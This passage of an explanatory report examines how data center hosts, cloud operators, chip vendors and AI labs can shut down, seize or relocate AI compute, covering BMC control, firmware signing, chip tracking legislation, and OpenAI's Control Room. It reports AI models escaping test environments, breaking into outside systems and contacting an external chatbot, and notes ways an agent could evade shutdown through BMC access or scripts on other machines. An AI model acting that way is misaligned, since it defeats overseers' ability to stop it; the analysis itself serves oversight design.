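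The US Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Interim Order on Phase 1 of Motion to Assume Executory Contracts* (2024) describes what happened next. A county judge ordered Whinstone to restore the power after a hearing on December 5, so the machines were apparently off for at least a week. In January 2024, with that order still in force, Whinstone cut the power to one of the buildings again after a spill of the fluid that cooled Rhodium's machines. An emergency arbitrator ordered Whinstone to restore power and access to the site. In March an appeals court overturned the judge's order because its wording wasn't specific enough, but did not decide who was right about the contracts.

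Whinstone maintained that Rhodium had broken the hosting agreements. In a quarterly filing reproduced in CapEdge's *Legacy Hosting Customer Disputes*, Riot put the claims at more than $26 million and described the agreements as already terminated. The bankruptcy court, which took up the dispute after Rhodium filed for bankruptcy in August 2024, found that all 25 agreements were still in effect. The 2023 notice had demanded about $13.6 million, but Whinstone's own expert put the shortfall below $200,000 under the calculation the court considered correct, and an earlier overpayment of about $1.5 million would have covered that. The court also rejected the spills as grounds for termination. Whinstone's operations manager had written that it wasn't reasonable to stop production every time fluid reached the ground.

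There is therefore more than Rhodium's accusation to show what Whinstone did, but the motive is still only alleged. Bloomberg Law's *Bankrupt Rhodium Hits Bitcoin Miner Riot With $300 Million Suit* (2025) reported that Rhodium sued for more than $300 million, alleging that Whinstone had diverted Rhodium's power to Riot. If so, Whinstone could profit from the cut by reassigning the electricity, without using Rhodium's machines. A data center landlord could do the same to an AI tenant where power is scarce and other tenants are waiting.

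Rhodium won the ruling, but in December 2025 a judge approved its plan to wind down, which included a $185 million deal with Whinstone for nearly all its assets (Bloomberg Law, *Bankrupt Bitcoin Miner Rhodium Approved to Wind Down Operations*, 2025).

### What custody adds to a power switch

If a host can only cut the power, the tenant can collect its machines and start again elsewhere. A host that controls physical access to the machines can prevent that, and in some cases it can use them itself. McDermott Will & Schulte (2025), the law firm that represented the mining company Block Mining, describes a host in Washington State that reduced the power to Block Mining's computers, shut off its remote monitoring and began to collect the bitcoin for itself. When Block Mining's team traveled to the site, it found the doors locked. The firm is not a neutral source, but a federal judge ruled without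 a trial that the host was liable for unlawfully keeping the machines.

A similar case arose in Pennsylvania. In March 2025 a Delaware judge temporarily barred the host, Mawson, from using more than 20,000 of a tenant's mining machines or blocking access to them, according to Law360's *Host Co. Can't Force Bitcoin Miner From Pa. Property, For Now* (2025). The dispute was purportedly over a $17,000 interest fee and the tenant's plans to move. The judge issued the order before a full hearing, so it didn't settle what Mawson had done.

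Bitcoin machines are unusually easy to take over. Each performs one standard calculation, and whoever operates it can profit by redirecting the reward to a different account. An AI server does nothing useful until someone installs an operating system, connects it to the cluster network and gives it a program to run. A facility operator with custody of the servers could hire people to erase them and set them up again, since physical possession makes it possible to bypass many missing passwords. This would take days or weeks, or longer without the cooperation of whoever controls the servers' management systems and network switches. The resulting cluster would not have the lab's model, data or software.

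Cutting the power also erases the weights and data in a server's working memory, which a custodian might want to read, and leaves only what is on the disks. If the lab stored unencrypted checkpoints there, anyone with the disks also has the model, much as anyone who opened Twitter's trucks would have had its user data. Reading the contents of memory requires attacking the machine while it is still running, which takes specialized equipment and considerably more skill than cutting the power.

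## Remote management, firmware and chip vendors

A cloud operator can switch off a server from another country without cutting the building's power. It does this through the BMC, a small management computer inside each server that runs on standby power whenever the server is plugged in. An administrator logs in over the management network, often through a standard interface called Redfish, which lets one script send the same command to thousands of servers.

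### What a BMC can do

An administrator with a BMC login can cut a server's power immediately, without a normal shutdown, and keep it off. They can also start the server from a disk image supplied over the network, then erase its disks and install a different operating system. On many servers, they can also replace the firmware if the vendor has signed the new version. The tenant's operating system can't block these actions. Even if a tenant locks the cloud operator out of every account on a bare-metal server, the operator can still shut it down or wipe it through the BMC.

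The servers' owner, usually the cloud operator in bare-metal rental, normally holds the BMC passwords. In the fictional case, the cloud operator's staff could run a script that switched off all 13,300 of the lab's servers within minutes. They could also halt a training run by switching off just a handful. Someone inside the building could prevent this by unplugging the management network, but the lab's staff are elsewhere.

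Many server makers license their BMC software from AMI, an American firmware company, so servers from competing brands run versions of the same product, MegaRAC. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a MegaRAC flaw, rated 10 out of 10 for severity, that let anyone who could reach a BMC over the network get past its login. That June the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited.

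To fix such a flaw, AMI corrects its code, each server maker builds the correction into its own firmware and tests it, and each operator installs the result on every affected server. An operator that buys from three brands to avoid depending on one supplier may have the same flaw in all three. Until the fix is installed, an operator's best protection is to keep the BMCs on an isolated network, which an intruder would have to break into first.

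### How signed firmware works

Firmware signing uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. The vendor keeps the private key secret and builds the public key, or a fingerprint of it, permanently into each chip. For each firmware version, the vendor computes a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the file, and signs the hash with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce one.

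When the chip powers on, it first runs a small program that the manufacturer built into the hardware and nobody can rewrite. This program computes the firmware's hash and checks the signature against it. If the signature is valid, the chip runs the firmware, which may check the next piece of software in the same way. If it isn't, the chip either stops booting or loads an earlier copy of the firmware. The chip already holds the public key, so the check needs no network connection or contact with the vendor.

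Old firmware still carries a valid signature, so an attacker could reinstall a version with a known flaw. To prevent this, the vendor gives each version a security number, and the chip records the lowest number it will accept by burning fuses, tiny links that it can never restore. A chip with four burned fuses rejects any version numbered below 4. If version 5 fixes a serious flaw, the chip burns a fifth fuse after the update, and the operator can't go back to version 4 even if version 5 slows its machines.

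A signing key gives a vendor operational control only if the vendor can also access the machines to install what it has signed. Vendors keep much of their code secret, so an operator usually can't tell exactly what a new version does, and a vendor could hide an unwelcome change in a routine update. The same kind of factory-installed key lets a chip sign statements about its own software, the basis of attestation. Some of the largest cloud companies depend less on their suppliers because they design their own boards and hold the signing keys for part of the firmware.

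### What a vendor can do to chips it has sold

A vendor that falls out with a customer can refuse to supply updates, repairs or licenses. The customer's GPUs keep working, but flaws go unfixed, broken parts are harder to replace, and new AI software may eventually require a driver that the customer can't get. These effects take months or years to matter, so a training run already under way would continue.

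NVIDIA sells software that divides one GPU among several virtual machines. Each virtual machine has to borrow a license from a license server, which tracks how many licenses are in use, and keep renewing it because it expires after a set time. A virtual GPU without a license starts normally, but its driver then restricts its performance. Customers can use a license server that NVIDIA hosts or run one on their own premises, and running their own removes the need for a constant connection to NVIDIA. The ordinary driver for a whole GPU, which a lab would use for training, needs no such license.

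| Vendor's action | Effect on chips already in use | What the vendor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses updates or support | They keep running, with unfixed flaws and aging software | Nothing |
| Refuses repairs and spare parts | They keep running until they fail | Nothing |
| Refuses to renew a software license | The licensed software slows or stops, and other programs continue | A customer that uses that software |
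| Releases firmware that limits the chip | None until someone installs it | An operator that installs it |
| Refuses to renew a license for the chip itself | The chip slows or stops when its license runs out | Chips built to require such a license |

The last row describes proposals. NVIDIA's data center GPUs don't have to check in with NVIDIA to start or keep running, so NVIDIA can't stop them by closing an account or withholding a renewal. If chips did require such a check, their vendor could stop workloads remotely.

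### The 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining

NVIDIA once deliberately slowed one kind of workload on chips it sold to the public. In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up graphics cards meant for video games. In February, NVIDIA released the GeForce RTX 3060, whose driver looked for signs of Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half without slowing games. To stop owners from removing the limit, NVIDIA had the driver, the chip and the card's firmware authenticate one another, so the card would reject modified firmware.

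The limit held for less than a month. In March NVIDIA published a test version of its driver for software developers, and later admitted that this version contained internal code that removed the limit on some setups. NVIDIA had signed the driver, so the cards accepted it. The company withdrew the download but couldn't delete the copies miners already had. It could only change the cards it hadn't sold yet, and from May it shipped versions that didn't work with that driver.

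Programmers then found ways around the limit by changing how their mining software used the card. By August 2021 they had recovered about 70% of full speed, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that it said restored full speed. In early 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ stole internal files from NVIDIA and demanded that the company remove the limit. The group also leaked two of NVIDIA's expired signing certificates for Windows software, which criminals used to make malware look like NVIDIA's own programs.

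The episode shows that a vendor can restrict a particular use without any connection to the chip if it plans the restriction before the sale. Ethereum mining was an unusually easy target because every miner had to run the same fixed calculation. Distinguishing forbidden AI training from permitted training or inference would be much harder, because they use largely the same arithmetic and a developer can rearrange its program. An AI lab could also spend far more on evading a limit than a hobbyist with a few graphics cards.

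### China's complaint about the H20

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a chip NVIDIA made for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. According to *Nvidia warns of disaster*, a news report, the regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. The regulator published no technical evidence.

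The claim may have grown out of the American debate. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who once designed chips, had said two months earlier that the technology for tracking chips after their sale was readily available and that much of it was already built into NVIDIA's products. Independent experts agreed, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. But secure keys and a network connection are only parts from which someone could build a tracking system. Turning them into a working tracker would take much more development, and building an off switch would take even more.

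NVIDIA answered in August with a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which it published in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. In the post, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". As a warning, he cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. Researchers soon found flaws that let people tamper with the system. Reber compared a kill switch in a GPU to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. He accepted features such as remotely wiping a phone because they are optional and the owner controls them.

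Reber's best point is that a universal off switch would create a single point of failure, since whoever stole the secret that controls it could stop hospitals' scanners as well as AI labs. NVIDIA already guards a secret of roughly this importance, its firmware signing key, but a thief who had that key would still need to install malicious firmware on each machine. A remote switch would remove that step. Reber's argument is weaker against a control that the buyer knows about and accepts before the purchase, because it would not be a secret backdoor. NVIDIA also has a commercial reason to oppose switches, since foreign customers may not want chips that an American company can turn off.

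NVIDIA's denial that the H20 can be shut down remotely is hard for a customer to verify, because NVIDIA writes and signs the firmware and nobody outside the company can examine all of it. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a remote shutdown on an H20, which supports the denial, but a later update could add one. A customer can keep its servers off the internet so that no outside command reaches them, but that wouldn't help against a chip built to stop unless it regularly received permission to continue.

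### The Chip Security Act

US lawmakers mainly want to know where the chips are. The Commerce Department's export office has too few staff to follow smugglers through a chain of sellers in several countries, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The Chip Security Act, which senators introduced on May 8, 2025, and House members a week later, is meant to make up for that shortage.

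One method that would satisfy the bill measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal. According to TechSpot, the chip communicates with a remote server over a secure channel, and the server estimates the chip's distance from the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers after a time *t* is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it must be within about 750 km. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is roughly 2,000 km away, so the chip can't be there. A smuggler can delay an answer to make a chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer. Former engineer Tim Fist told Reuters that the method would identify a chip's country but not its building.

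In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays a later MIT Technology Review interview in which Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, gives some support to the view that tracking is feasible, reporting that developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on NVIDIA's H100s. But such checks are easier to demonstrate with a willing owner than to use on a smuggler,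 who can disconnect the chip.

The bill wouldn't require that method. Companies could also rely on data center inspections or signed declarations, although Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September that the signal method was the cheapest, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Chipmakers would have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

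Accounts differ on whether the 2025 Chip Security Act could lead to kill switches in AI chips. A news report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* said the bill left that possibility open, perhaps because it ordered a one-year assessment of further security mechanisms. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, points in *The Chip Security Act* to wording that bars reading it as requiring a kill switch. These accounts may describe different versions, since the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten text. Infobae reports that the Act would let officials find diverted chips but not disable them.

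The committee voted 42 to 0 for the Act on March 26, 2026 (The Lobby, *Chip Security Act*). Huizenga, its Republican sponsor in the House, had tried to attach it to the previous year's defense bill (Huizenga 2025, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*). Support grew in November 2026, when a US investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of NVIDIA, drew attention to suspected smuggling to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export law. On December 3, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to put the Act in the final defense bill (Eastland, Bloomberg, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century but had not yet passed this one, so in early December 2026 the Act was close to becoming law.

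### NVIDIA's own monitoring software

While the bill was pending, NVIDIA built a tool that does part of the same job. NVIDIA announced it in December 2025 and now calls it Fleet Intelligence. NVIDIA first described it as optional software that let data center operators monitor the power use, temperature and errors of their GPUs. The customer installs a small program called an agent on each server, and the agent sends measurements to a service that NVIDIA hosts. The agent can read data but can't change a GPU's settings. Even if NVIDIA found smuggled GPUs this way, it couldn't switch them off, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out.

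The version NVIDIA released in May 2026 can also check whether someone has tampered with a GPU's firmware. Once a day, or on request, each GPU reports measurements of its firmware and signs them with a key that traces back to NVIDIA. An NVIDIA service compares them with the expected values. The check works only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H200 and H20.

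On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require GPU-focused cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, so that they could prove the identity and location of their chips to US export inspectors. It said the software already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that NVIDIA hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what the penalties will be. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that NVIDIA makes monitoring a condition of official partner status in that region.

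NVIDIA's power here is commercial. If an operator removes the agent, its GPUs keep running, but NVIDIA may refuse to sell it more, which may be threat enough for a growing company. New US rules from the same month require a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a supplier with Malaysian customers who would gladly promise to install the software if that helped them get approval. Operators also have legal reasons to cooperate, because US export controls apply to a GPU for as long as it exists. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* warns that even a company that only houses a tenant's GPUs may be liable.

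The requirement is hard to enforce on bare-metal rentals because the agent runs in the server's operating system, which belongs to the tenant. In the fictional case, the cloud operator would need the lab's cooperation to install the agent, and the lab could remove it later. The lab might also object because NVIDIA would see how busy the GPUs were and how much power they drew. This data would reveal when a training run started and stopped, but not what the model was learning.

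### Proposals for an off switch in the chip

Foster wants to go further than tracking. His original 2025 plan would also have stopped chips from starting up without a proper export license. He has said he'll introduce a bill in 2027 requiring advanced GPUs to have a license to operate, and each chip would have to verify the license before connecting.

Researchers on hardware-enabled governance, the use of chip features to enforce rules about AI, have worked out how to do this without a remote command. In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and other researchers at RAND proposed "offline licensing", and Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security proposed similar operating licenses. An authority signs a license that allows one particular chip a fixed amount of computing. The chip checks the signature, much as it checks firmware, and tracks how much of the allowance it has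 used. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows until the operator loads a new license. The license can arrive on a USB stick, so the authority never needs a connection to the chip. The owner knows about the arrangement from the start.

This answers part of NVIDIA's objection, because there is no secret command for a hacker to steal. The key that signs the licenses would still be a single point of failure, and its holder would decide who could compute. If chips needed new licenses every 30 days, an authority that decided to stop a lab would wait 15 days on average, and up to 30. With daily licenses it would wait at most a day, but a one-day failure at the licensing office could stop every lab. The chips would also need to reliably block old firmware, or an operator could reinstall a version that predates the license check. Someone with physical possession and enough skill might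 defeat the counter anyway, as miners defeated a simpler limit.

In a 2025 keynote, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, argued that software safety measures assume people can always "pull the plug on the hardware", and that this may not hold because AI models are "really devious". He called for real-time off switches in AI clusters, built-in monitoring for abnormal behavior and secure parts of the chip for running sensitive code, according to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*. Ho wants the owner to be able to stop its machines even when it can't trust the software running on them, whereas NVIDIA's Reber objected to outsiders being able to stop them.

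His concern became less hypothetical in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its internal models had escaped its test environment and broken into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* describes the incident and two responses. Members of Congress proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, aimed at AI developers, and in September NVIDIA launched Sentry, a product meant to monitor AI agents at the hardware level and quarantine those that go outside their boundaries.

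An owner can already cut off its own machines by opening a breaker, and no program on a server can close the breaker again unless it can reach the breaker's controls over a network. The BMC offers more precise control than a breaker, but it is a networked computer whose software has a history of serious flaws. An AI agent that obtained BMC passwords could switch servers back on or lock out the administrators. A dedicated switch would improve on the BMC only if nothing running on the servers could reach its controls, and operators can get much of that benefit today by keeping the management network separate from the machines it manages.

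## How a cloud operator can stop, move or replace a workload

A cloud operator can stop most workloads without using the BMC. It can do so with a control plane command, much like the one a customer uses to delete a machine, and can limit the effect to one customer.

### The control plane step by step

The operator runs every system that handles a customer's request for 64 GPU servers, so its staff can refuse or reverse any step. First, an identity service checks which account sent the request and what that account may do. The scheduler then finds free servers, ideally close together on the network. The hypervisor on each server creates a virtual machine, or a DPU connects a bare-metal server to the customer's private network. Finally, a storage service attaches the customer's disks, and a key management service releases the keys that decrypt them.

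An operator usually starts suspending a customer by disabling its account. The customer's engineers then can't create or change machines, but their training run continues because the servers don't use the identity service while they calculate. Engineers with direct logins to the servers' operating systems can also still use the servers.

The scheduler can stop a run directly. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source scheduler, lets an administrator bar a server from taking new work, evict the programs on it or delete a customer's jobs. By default, an evicted program gets 30 seconds to shut down. Accidents at OpenAI, which schedules its own models, show that faults in such systems can disrupt running services. In one, OpenAI reported, a protective mechanism had paused some scheduling while automated software kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the pause ended, all the changes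 ran at once and took several inference engines (the programs that run its models) out of service, disrupting several models for about 30 minutes. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) describes a faulty change to a control plane that mainly handled low-priority work. The control plane also managed some live services, so errors in ChatGPT's search rose for about 35 minutes.

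An operator can also lose its usual means of stopping workloads if the control plane fails. OpenAI described an outage in which a new monitoring service made every server in its clusters send demanding requests to Kubernetes. The requests overwhelmed the control plane in most of the large clusters. Programs can keep running on a server while Kubernetes is down, but administrators would have to use the BMC or the breakers to stop them.

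Below the scheduler, the hypervisor can pause a virtual machine and keep its memory, or shut it down and lose the contents of its memory. Either action halts a training run, and the other servers eventually time out.

Cloud operators can also cut off a workload's storage, but this works more slowly. They typically encrypt customers' disks. If the operator disables a disk's key, a server that has already opened the disk may keep using it, but no server can open it again. Deleting the key makes the data unrecoverable, so Amazon waits at least seven days before deleting one. Keeping the keys outside the cloud helps a customer prevent the operator from reading its disks, but the operator can still cut off access to them.

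| What the operator does | Effect on a running job | On bare metal | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disables the account | Continues, but the customer can't manage its machines | Same | Restore the account |
| Evicts the job through the scheduler | Stops | Rarely possible, since the tenant usually runs its own scheduler | Restart from a checkpoint |
| Pauses the virtual machine | Stops, with memory intact | Not possible | Resume, if the job's connections have survived |
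| Switches the machine off | Stops and loses its memory | Possible through the BMC | Restart from a checkpoint |
| Detaches the network or disks | Soon stalls | Possible through the DPU | Reconnect, then usually restart |
| Disables the encryption key | Continues until it has to reopen a disk | Same for disks the operator supplies | Re-enable the key |
| Deletes the disks or the key | Loses its saved data | Same, and the BMC can be used to erase local disks | Impossible once any waiting period ends |

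In the fictional case, the cloud operator would see 13,300 servers but not the jobs running on them. It could detach the servers' boot disks or switch them off, but if the lab were using some for training and others for inference, it would have to work out which were which. It could make a good guess from their power draw and network traffic.

Even in a managed cloud, the operator has only coarse control over a deployed AI model. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) note in *Deployment corrections*, a framework for responding to dangerous models after release, that cloud operators may share the developer's ability to remove a model from use entirely. Only the developer can restrict particular features, for example by substituting a limited version. The operator matters more when the model's weights are public or stolen, because the developer then cannot withdraw the model, but the operator can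 find out who is running a copy and shut it down.

Heim and colleagues propose regulations that would require cloud operators to refuse computing to developers who lack a required license and to disable AI systems that behave uncontrollably, such as one that spreads like a computer worm. Shutting down a system is easier than tracing an incident back to the right operator, which O'Brien and colleagues expect will need further work.

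### Interruptible machines

Every day, cloud operators stop workloads that customers are paying for. They sell spare capacity at a large discount on the condition that they may take it back, and taking it back is called preemption. Amazon warns customers two minutes before it reclaims one of these machines, while Google and Microsoft may give as little as 30 seconds. The operators chose these notice periods, which the technology doesn't require. Operators promise not to preempt machines rented at full price, but they can still stop them with the same command.

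Whether two minutes is enough depends on how fast the tenant can save its work. Suppose a lab is training a model with a trillion parameters. Training typically stores about 12 bytes per parameter, for the parameter itself and two running averages that guide its next adjustment, so a full checkpoint takes up about 12 terabytes. If the lab's storage accepts 100 gigabytes per second, saving the checkpoint takes 120 seconds. The lab would barely finish within Amazon's two-minute warning and would not finish within a 30-second one. Storage ten times as fast would need only 12 seconds, which is one reason large training clusters have expensive storage.

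### Why a running GPU job is hard to move

Operators routinely move ordinary virtual machines without customers noticing. In live migration, the hypervisor copies a machine's memory to another server while the machine keeps running, then copies whatever changed in the meantime, and repeats until little remains. It then pauses the machine, often for less than a second, to copy the rest, and resumes it on the new server.

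Live migration usually doesn't work for virtual machines with GPUs. For speed, operators usually give a virtual machine direct use of its GPUs, so the hypervisor can't read their memory or track their calculations. The program's ordinary memory also contains addresses that are valid only on one particular GPU. Google uses live migration to keep ordinary machines running during maintenance, but it stops most machines with GPUs.

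A distributed training run is harder to copy because its workers, the cooperating programs that each usually control one GPU, constantly exchange results. A usable copy has to capture all the workers at a consistent point. If one worker is copied after it sends a result and another is copied before it receives that result, neither copy contains the result and the run can't resume from them.

### Microsoft's Singularity

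Microsoft built a system that solved these problems for its own AI workloads, which Shukla, Sivathanu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Singularity*. It is designed to treat a worldwide fleet of hundreds of thousands of accelerators as a single pool. The system can preempt any job, move it to another region or change the number of GPUs it uses, without requiring the job's owner to change any code.

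Singularity puts a separate program called the device proxy between each worker and its GPU. All the worker's GPU commands go through the proxy, which keeps anything tied to a particular chip out of the worker's own memory, so the existing open-source tool CRIU can save that memory. To keep the saved state consistent across workers, the proxies use the job's own communication channels to agree on a moment when no exchange is in progress. Singularity then saves the memory of the workers and their GPUs, uploads it to Azure storage, downloads it onto other machines and restarts each worker at the instruction where it stopped.

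Singularity can also shrink a job to fewer GPUs by making several workers take turns on the same GPU. The job still appears to have its original number of workers but runs more slowly. The table shows how many seconds each operation took on some of the models Microsoft's engineers tested.

| Model | Parameters | GPUs | Move to other GPUs | Shrink to half the GPUs | Expand back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
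| PyramidNet (images) | 24 million | 16 | 28 s | 31 s | 30 s |
| ResNet50 (images) | 26 million | 16 | 58 s | 67 s | 59 s |
| GPT-2 (text) | 1.8 billion | 32 | 72 s | 122 s | 97 s |
| Internal Microsoft model (text) | 8 billion | 32 | 141 s | 228 s | 181 s |

Uploading and downloading took most of the migration time, including 98 of the 141 seconds for the largest model. While a job ran normally, the proxy slowed it by less than 3%, and some jobs ran slightly faster because the engineers had improved how commands reach the GPU. A migration only paused the job, with no work lost.

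Shukla and colleagues used these abilities to sell service tiers with different levels of interruption. The premium tier would deliver about 95% of the speed of dedicated GPUs and the standard tier about 70%, though they described these figures as illustrative. A job that needs 100 hours on dedicated machines would therefore take at most about 105 hours on the premium tier and 143 on the standard tier. Jobs on the basic tier had no guarantee and would be preempted frequently.

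The engineers tested their system on NVIDIA's V100 chips, which were already several years old, with at most 32 workers. The lab's run uses about 1,700 times as many GPUs. More servers can upload in parallel, so a migration wouldn't take 1,700 times as long, but the measurements are little help in estimating how long it would take. Moving a run of that size also requires an empty cluster of the same size. Shukla and colleagues describe the more practical use of moving small jobs so that a large one can run on neighboring machines.

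With Singularity, an operator can move a job without the customer's help, and the saved copy it uses to do so contains the model's weights. But the method depends on software that loads into the customer's own programs. An operator can include that software in a managed service, but on bare metal the tenant would have to install it.

Microsoft later continued the work under the name Project Forge. In 2024 NVIDIA released a utility that saves a program's GPU state through the ordinary driver, and CRIU can now use it, so other operators no longer have to build their own proxy. They still need a way to bring all the workers of a large job to the same point. In December 2025 Amazon instead introduced "checkpointless" training on its managed clusters, where a replacement server copies the run's state from servers that are still working. This helps when one server fails, but if an operator switches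 off every server at once, no working copy remains.

### What a sudden stop costs the lab

If the lab saves a checkpoint every hour and the operator cuts it off at a random moment, the lab loses half an hour of work on average. The fictional cluster has about 53,300 GPUs before rounding, so the loss is about 26,700 GPU-hours, or about $107,000 at an assumed price of $4 per GPU-hour. Loading the checkpoint and reconnecting the servers might take another 20 minutes, or about 17,800 GPU-hours.

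Labs have reason to save more often than that, because large clusters break down frequently. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, or one every 2.8 hours. A standard approximation for the best interval between checkpoints is √(2δM), where δ is the time needed to save a checkpoint and M is the average time between interruptions. If saving takes one minute and interruptions come every three hours, the best interval is about 19 minutes. The lab would then lose about 8,400 GPU-hours of work in an unannounced stop.

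The lab loses 1.28 million GPU-hours for every day it has no machines, 48 times the average loss with hourly checkpoints. Meanwhile, the operator can erase the servers' disks, reset the GPUs and rent the machines to another customer. If the operator later restores the lab's account, the lab gets its files back, but the run may still end if no comparable cluster is free.

### Parler, UniSuper and Unit 8200

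A cloud operator can suspend a customer completely, as Amazon did with Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. On January 9, 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon told Parler that it would suspend its account just before midnight the next day, Pacific time. It cited 98 posts that it said encouraged violence, and promised to preserve Parler's data for transfer elsewhere. Parler went offline on schedule. Its chief executive had predicted an outage of up to a week, but other suppliers also dropped the company, and a federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore its service. Parler returned on February 15 with a different host. A day's notice was enough time to save data but not to find a new supplier, and an AI lab would have a harder time finding a comparable cluster.

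In May 2024, Google accidentally deleted the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members. UniSuper ran much of its business on machines that Google managed. When Google's staff set up the service a year earlier, they left one field blank in an internal tool, which gave the private cloud a fixed term of one year. When the term ended, the system deleted the private cloud automatically. It sent no warning because no customer had asked for the deletion. Members couldn't log in to their accounts for about a week.

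The deletion also destroyed the duplicate that UniSuper kept in a second location, since both copies belonged to the same private cloud. Backups in a separate Google storage service and with another provider survived and made recovery possible. An AI tenant's checkpoint in the same account as its GPUs protects against a power cut but perhaps not against deletion through the operator's control plane. A checkpoint with a second company protects against both, but gives that company a copy of the weights.

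Microsoft's action against Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency, was much narrower. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the unit was storing vast numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls in Microsoft's Azure cloud, mainly in the Netherlands. After a review, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on September 25 that the company had disabled services for a unit of the Israeli defense ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft's other work for the Israeli military continued. Microsoft could be this selective because a cloud operator assigns every service to an account.

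By then the suspension could do little about the recordings. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved up to 8,000 terabytes out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first article, and that intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Moving that much data over a single 100-gigabit-per-second connection would take more than a week, so the unit probably had greater capacity. The lab's 12-terabyte checkpoint would take 16 minutes over the same connection. Operators that investigate before they act, as Microsoft did for seven weeks, give a tenant ample time to leave with its model. They can instead block outgoing transfers before they investigate.

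### OpenAI's Control Room

Tenants can build their own controls into the software they run, and these can be more precise than the operator's. OpenAI introduced one on November 9, 2026. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research workloads and stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system covers all research inference, including running models as agents during training and evaluation.

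Control Room can stop a job by denying it permission, which makes inference engines refuse its requests, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026). A researcher's program first registers with Control Room and receives a job ID that links the program to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run. The program attaches this ID to every request it sends to an inference engine. Before answering, the engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Control Room denies permission if a person or a monitoring system has stopped the job.

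The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from caching, according to The Indian Express. The system receives too many requests to check permissions each time, so it briefly reuses recent ones, and a job can keep running until its last cached permission expires. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because researchers write many different programs and change them often. The engines share a small number of uniform code paths, so the company has far fewer places to protect. When a job is stopped, its program keeps running but gets no more output from the model. The job can't escape by ignoring a shutdown instruction, because it never receives one.

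That also limits what Control Room can stop. If an AI agent has already launched a script on another machine, the script can keep running after the agent stops. Ordinary pretraining, in which a model learns from existing text without generating its own, makes no inference requests, so a check on those requests wouldn't stop it. Control Room doesn't free any GPUs either. To do that, or to stop the script or the pretraining, OpenAI would still need its scheduler or a cloud operator's help.

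The launch followed an incident in September, when a research model got around the internet restrictions of its training environment and contacted an external chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring caught it and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run didn't stop automatically. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, partly because of confusion over whether it should have stopped, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Control Room's 35 seconds start only when someone or something gives the order to stop, so the system wouldn't shorten the time spent deciding whether to give it.

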